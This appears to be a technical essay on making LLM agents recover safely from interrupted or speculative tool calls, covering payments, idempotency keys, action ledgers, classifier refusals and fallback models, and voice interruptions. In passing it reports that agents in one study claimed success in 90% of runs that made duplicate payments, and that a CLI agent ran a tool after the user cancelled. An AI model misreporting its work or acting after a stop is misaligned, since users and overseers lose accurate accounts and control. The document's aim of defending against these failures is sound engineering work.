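SPECMEM's gate depends on accurate labels, and a tool's name can be misleading. A tool called `check_availability` might reserve a seat for 15 minutes. Reading an email might mark it as read, so its owner never notices it. If the runtime makes 200 early calls a day to the seat tool and 10% of its guesses are wrong, it reserves 20 unwanted seats a day.

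Some tools can't be given one label that is correct for every call. A shell command can list files or delete them. Song and colleagues mention payments that are safe to try early only if the call includes an idempotency key. They suggest a gate that judges each call and has three possible outcomes instead of two.

A runtime should treat an unlabelled tool as unsafe. Developers can test the tools they have labelled safe by running each one in a test account and comparing the account before and after. This won't reveal changes on someone else's server, but it would catch changes to the account such as a reserved seat or an email marked as read.

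### Reads that leave traces

A wrong read wastes money when the service charges per request, and launching three guesses per step can roughly triple the bill. A wrong read can also leave a record. Wang and colleagues note that SpecAgent can delete a rejected read from the agent's history, but an external service may still have it in its access log. In a hospital, that log could show that an employee had opened a patient's file that nobody had asked for.

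The query itself may also be private. The voice assistant sends searches to a remote service while the user is still speaking, so if someone starts to ask about the symptoms of an illness and then changes their mind, the search company may already have received the query.

SPECMEM's experiments show another way information can leak. When all users shared one memory of past calls, between 14% and 68% of a user's drafts came from other people's histories. Running such a draft could send one customer's order number to an outside service during another customer's session. Giving each user a separate memory removes this problem and only slightly reduces the average number of tokens the main model accepts per draft, from 20.06 to 19.91.

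The "read-only" test is slightly too permissive for calls that leave the company's own systems. A developer could let the runtime guess freely which internal lookups to run early, but allow early external searches only when the query contains no personal information.

### Refunds and other repairs

Ye and colleagues count "refund/replace" among the repairs that can make a wrong early action acceptable. SPECMEM's definition of a safe tool also includes calls whose effects the system can compensate for, although its simulation treats moving money as unsafe. Under a loose reading of either, a payment tool could run early as long as a refund tool exists.

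Compensation means taking a second action to make up for the first, whereas a rollback removes the first before anyone outside has noticed it. A refund is a second payment, which may take days, the bank may charge for it, and the recipient of the original payment has to cooperate. The only way to compensate for an email is to send another one. None of Fareed's three conditions would allow a payment to run early just because the company could ask for the money back.

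Compensation is still necessary for mistakes that have got through, and Cordon records what it has released partly for that purpose. But even if all ten wrong recipients in the payment example returned the money promptly, the company would still have 20 extra entries on its bank statement, and the right suppliers would still be waiting to be paid.

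## What to do when a response is stopped after an action has begun

Even a correct payment can go wrong if the response stops while the bank is processing it. The program then has to find out whether the money was sent and make sure a retry doesn't send it twice.

| What happens | What stops at once | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A safety classifier refuses | the first model's output | tools that have started, and a second model's output if the developer has set one up |
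| The response reaches its length limit | the model's output | tools that have started |
| The connection breaks | the arrival of events | the model, provider-run tools and client-run tools |
| The user presses stop | usually the display of new text | the model and any running tool, unless the program cancels them |
| A speaker interrupts a voice agent | the model's response | audio waiting to play, and tools in the background |

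Waiting for an acceptable stop reason before running client tools prevents many of these problems. But after the payment has started, a user can still press stop, or the connection to the bank can break.

### What a stop button stops

When a user presses stop, a program can hide new text, tell the provider to stop generating, or cancel its tools, but some programs can't do all three. *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, reports that users of a Ruby library complained they could only stop reading a stream, while the model kept generating text and they kept being charged for it.

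A June 2026 bug report on GitHub describes a worse case in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The program kept reading the stream after the user cancelled. It then received a tool call, ran it and wrote a file.

Stopping the response and cancelling the tool may not stop an action that has already begun. Once a payment request has reached the bank, closing the connection only keeps the program from receiving the bank's reply. After a stop, the program should refuse all further calls from that response, cancel what it can, and treat any request it has already sent as unresolved.

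Lost connections need similar care. Claude Code retries a request up to ten times if a server error arrives before any of the response has streamed, but according to Anthropic it doesn't always retry if the response fails partway through. That seems sensible, since a tool may already have started by then.

### Anthropic's handling of a refusal partway through

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier stops one of the company's models mid-answer, the program using the model should discard the partial output. If the program has already run a tool call from that output, discarding the call doesn't undo its effects.

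Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also tells developers to reset the conversation by removing or rewording the turn that caused the refusal, or by clearing the history. Its sample code clears the whole history. An office assistant that did the same would lose every mention of the payments it had made, so the program needs to keep its record of payments outside the conversation.

Developers can instead set a fallback, so that a second model takes over within the same request. In a streamed response, the handover works as follows:

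1. The server closes the block that the first model was writing.
2. It sends a block of type `fallback`, which marks the boundary between the models.
3. The second model continues from the partial answer, of which it receives only the text blocks.

Without streaming, the response leaves out the first model's partial output, and the second model answers without it. The client can't run the first model's unfinished calls because it never receives them. But if a provider-run tool had already changed something, the response presumably wouldn't show that either.

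On the next turn, the program sends the conversation back to the API. It keeps the text before the last `fallback` block but drops any client-run tool calls there. It keeps a provider-run call from that part only if the call has a matching result.

### How the second model can repeat a payment

The following failure is inferred from Anthropic's documentation, which doesn't describe it. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to pay Northgate's invoice 2291 and summarise a security test. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work can trigger its classifiers, so the summary could cause the response to be stopped after the payment has begun.

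1. The first model writes "I'll pay the invoice first" and a payment call for 1,250.
2. The client runs the call as soon as its block closes, and the bank accepts the payment.
3. The first model starts the summary, and a classifier stops it.
4. The second model receives the user's request and the first model's text, but not the payment call or its result.
5. It finishes the summary and writes a new payment call. The response ends with the stop reason `tool_use`.
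6. The client pays Northgate again.

A client that waits for the end of the stream can make the same mistake. The complete response contains both payment calls and ends with a normal tool request, so the function `calls_to_pass_on` from the section on complete tool calls would return both. If the refusal had come in the middle of a call, the function would have rejected the whole response, including the second model's valid calls. The client can fix both problems by first discarding everything up to the last `fallback` block:

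```
def after_last_fallback(blocks):
    start = 0
    for i, block in enumerate(blocks):
        if block.type == "fallback":
            start = i + 1
    return blocks[start:]
```

This doesn't help a client that starts payments early, because the first payment has already gone.

Developers who write the retry themselves face the same gap. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lets the second model continue the partial answer without repeating completed provider-run calls, but the program has to leave out any client-run call that has no result. The credit discounts the retry, and its token expires after five minutes. Some retries can't use the token, and the provider-run tools then run again. A repeated search costs a little money, but a tool that posts messages might post the same one twice.

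In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar failure. Their agent sent money through a simulated bank, crashed, and restarted from a checkpoint saved before the transfer. It then wrote the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all 10 trials with a restart and in none of the 10 without one. The tests used only one model, Qwen3-32B, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or related problems in 12 agent frameworks.

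### Idempotency keys that survive a rewritten call

An idempotency key is an identifier that the program sends with a request so that repeating the request doesn't repeat its effect. According to its *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves the first result for each key and returns it whenever the same key arrives again. If the request's details have changed, Stripe returns an error instead of making a second charge.

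The key works only if both attempts carry the same one.

| Key made from | When the second model rewrites the call | Another weakness |
|---|---|---|
| the call's identifier | new key, second payment | none needed |
| a hash of all the arguments | new key if one character differs | it can block two genuine identical payments |
| selected arguments, such as supplier and amount | same key unless one of them changes | it can block a second payment of the same amount |
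| the user's task and the invoice | same key | the program has to store the task |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) creates a key by hashing the agent's identifier, the type of action, the arguments and a block of time. If the first model labels a payment "Invoice 2291" and the second writes "Northgate invoice 2291", the keys differ. Identical calls also get different keys if they fall in different blocks of time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) creates its key from only chosen arguments and, by default, recognises a repeated key for 24 hours. If the label is left out, rewording it doesn't change the key, but changing the amount still does.

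A program can instead create a key such as `task-8841/pay/2291` from the user's task before it sends the first payment. Neither model writes the key, so a new call identifier or a reworded label can't change it. The invoice number at the end distinguishes payments within the same task. If the user later asks for a new payment, that request is a new task with its own key.

If the second model writes 12,500 instead of 1,250, the task key stays the same and Stripe returns an error. The program should then look up the first payment instead of creating a new key. If the second model picks a different invoice, the key changes, so the program also has to check whether the task already has a payment that the user didn't ask to repeat.

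In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs with faults such as timeouts and double deliveries. When every tool that could create a duplicate accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests where the original request arrived late, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. Two agents changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both duplicated the action. Having the program set the key is safer than leaving it to the model.

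Idempotency keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. If a program crashes on Friday afternoon and restarts on Monday, Stripe may treat the old key as new. According to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), an expired key "does not justify a retry".

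Some interfaces don't require an idempotency key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol that requires one in its web interface but makes it optional in its version for MCP tools. An agent using the MCP version could therefore complete a purchase without a key, and repeating the call could repeat the payment.

### A record of actions

The program needs its own record of every action that changes something. It should store the record on disk, outside the conversation and any checkpoint it might restore.

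| State | When the program records it | What to do after an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | the call is complete and valid | discard the call, since nothing has happened |
| Approved | the call has passed its checks | hold it, and check it again before any restart |
| Started | just before the request goes out | change the state to unknown |
| Finished | the bank has confirmed success or failure | report the result, and never repeat a success |
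| Unknown | the request may have gone out, but no reliable answer has come | find out what happened before doing anything else |

The order matters most for "started", which the program should record before it sends the payment. If it sent the payment first and crashed before updating the record, it would restart, find the payment marked only as approved, and send it again. Recording "started" first can leave an entry for a payment that never went out, but a query to the bank can usually resolve that.

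The program should change "approved" to "started" in a single operation, as with using up an approval. Each entry should also contain the task, the key, the exact arguments, the bank's reference and whether the user has been told.

The record should also include used approvals. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just after a manager had approved the deletion of one customer's data, then tried to use the same approval to delete another customer's. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it both times, but a service that kept a list of used approvals refused the second request.

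*Permission to Retry* (2026) compares four recovery policies on 42 sequences of interruptions, on each of two platforms, LangGraph and Temporal. Reusing a stable key handled 31 of the 42 sequences correctly, and reconciling a ledger of actions handled all 42. With the stable key, the program reported 27 successes, but checks confirmed only 16. With the ledger, it reported 21 successes, all confirmed, and marked six cases as unknown. So a stable key prevents duplicate actions, but the program still needs a record to report correctly what happened.

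### The recovery procedure

After an interruption, the program takes five steps:

1. Freeze new calls that change something, including calls from other agents working on the same task.
2. Query the outside system about every unknown action, using the task key or the bank's reference.
3. Decide what to do with the finished actions. If the user still wants the payment, keep it and report it. If not, offer whatever compensation is possible.
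4. Tell the next model which actions have finished and which remain unknown.
5. Retry only the missing actions, with their original keys.

Step 2 is difficult because a query that finds no payment doesn't prove that the request failed. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that the request may still be on its way, or the payment may have gone through without showing up yet.

Li proves that queries alone can't settle this. Suppose a request times out at time t₀. In one case it never takes effect, and in the other it takes effect after a delay δ. Completed payments appear in the bank's list after a further delay λ. Until

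$$t_0 + \delta + \lambda,$$

every query gives the same answer in both cases. A program that eventually gives up waiting and pays again is right in the first case, but if δ is long enough, it pays twice in the second.

If the bank guarantees that a request takes effect within a time Δ or not at all, the program can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then query. Li measured how well different waiting times worked in two series of tests. Delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds in one series, while the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours in the other.

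| Policy | Completed exactly once, 90-second delay | Completed exactly once, variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query at once, then retry if nothing is there | 38% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes before the query | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour before the query | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Offer a key on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

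When the delay had a short, known limit, waiting worked better than using keys, because agents didn't always use the keys properly. When delays varied, keys were faster and more reliable than waiting.

Having no way to query whether an action happened can be safer than having an unreliable one. Among the strongest models, duplicates were less common for actions that the agent couldn't check (13%) than for actions that it could (28% to 31%). When agents couldn't query, they usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened. A program should also ask a person if it has neither a valid key nor a reliable limit on the delay.

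A developer who also controls the service can remove some of the doubt about whether an action took effect. In the design from *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), the service saves the request's identifier and the effect in the same database transaction, so it saves both or neither. If the reply gets lost, the client can use that identifier to query the service or retry the request.

Step 4 conflicts with server-side fallback, which hands over to the second model within a single request, so the program can't add anything for that model. Anthropic's ready-made retry code has the same limitation because it resends the original request. With a manual retry, the program can add a sentence such as "Invoice 2291: 1,250 paid at 10:02, do not pay again". But a retry that uses the credit must leave the earlier messages unchanged, so adding the sentence means giving up the discount.

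The sentence makes a repeated call less likely but can't prevent one. If the model requests the payment anyway, the program should find the finished entry in its record and return the stored result. Zheng and colleagues similarly propose having another language model compare the new call with the old one. If the two mean the same thing, the program returns the old result. Otherwise, it blocks the new call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built this yet, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes.

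Before step 5, the developer should also turn off automatic retries in client libraries for actions without keys. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Interruptions in a voice conversation

Google's Live API, its interface for spoken conversations with Gemini models, sends a `toolCallCancellation` message when an interruption cancels tool calls the model has already issued. According to Google's *Live API*, the message lists calls that "should not have been executed". If those calls had side effects, clients "may attempt to undo" them, but Google doesn't require it.

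The server sends this message only when the client interrupts the model's turn, so a broken connection doesn't trigger it. Resuming a session during a tool call can also lose data. If the lost data included a payment, the model could request that payment again, as it could after a fallback.

By default, the Live API interrupts the model when the user starts to speak, but the user may not want to cancel anything. In an example from Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, a user asks for the time in New York while the program books a flight in the background. When the program receives a cancellation message, it should drop any call that hasn't started. If a payment has already gone out, the program should ask the user before trying to reverse it.

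The Live API may also repeat calls without an interruption. On Google's forum, the developer marcelo7 reported duplicate calendar events from an earlier Gemini model (*Multimodal Live API (v1beta) triggers identical tool calls twice in rapid succession*). The developer worked around this by ignoring any identical call that arrived within about three seconds, but that would also drop a deliberate repeat, such as turning the volume up twice.

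Voice systems also have to track what the user has heard, because they produce speech faster than they play it. Suppose the assistant generates "I've paid Northgate 1,250, which leaves 300 in the account", and the user interrupts after 1.5 seconds. The full sentence has already reached the client, but the user has heard only the beginning.

OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how to remove the unheard part from the conversation. With WebRTC, a standard for live audio in browsers, or SIP, a standard for phone calls, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played and cuts the rest automatically. With WebSocket, a general-purpose connection, the client has to stop playback and send the number of milliseconds played. If it doesn't, the conversation still contains the whole sentence, and the model may never mention the balance again. Google has a similar signal, `interrupted`. When the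 client receives it, it should stop playback and empty its audio queue.

When a spoken response is cut off, OpenAI deletes the server's transcript so that the conversation contains no text the user hasn't heard. It doesn't provide a transcript of just the words that were played, because it can't align text and audio precisely enough. The deletion could also remove the only sentence in which the assistant reported a payment. The program should therefore mark a payment as reported only after the whole confirmation has played. If the user interrupts the confirmation, the program can repeat it or show it on the screen.

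### Testing every point of interruption

To test the recovery, the developer can reuse the stub bank from the payment gate's tests and have it keep its own ledger of payments. The developer interrupts a run at each of the points below, lets it recover and compares the ledger with what the user was told. The third column assumes that the task continues after the interruption, for example on a fallback model.

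| Point of interruption | Payments at that moment | Expected total if the task continues | Expected total if the user pressed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Approved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Started, request not yet sent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unknown, request still on its way | 0 | 1 | 1, unless the bank can cancel it |
| Unknown, bank has paid but the reply is lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finished, user not yet told | 1 | 1 | 1 |

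The tester counts three kinds of failure:

- Duplicated effects: every payment beyond the first for the same invoice, even if the company later gets the money back.
- Lost effects: payments that the user still wanted but that never happened.
- Unreported effects: payments that the user wasn't told about, including second payments. If the program can't determine the outcome, it should tell the user so.

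The tester needs all three counts. A program that never retries would make no duplicate payments but would leave many invoices unpaid. The tester also can't rely on the assistant's final message, since agents in Li's tests reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

Testing each of the five kinds of stop at each of the six points of interruption takes 30 runs. In the fallback runs, a stub should replace the second model and always request the payment again, with a new call identifier and a reworded label. The tester should then repeat the runs with a different amount, with an expired key, with a payment that goes through an hour late, and with a second crash during recovery.

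Some faults appear only at particular moments, so the tester should also interrupt several hundred runs at random times. If 300 such runs produce no duplicate, the true rate is probably below about 1% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a company with 20 interrupted payments a day could still make a double payment every five days on average.
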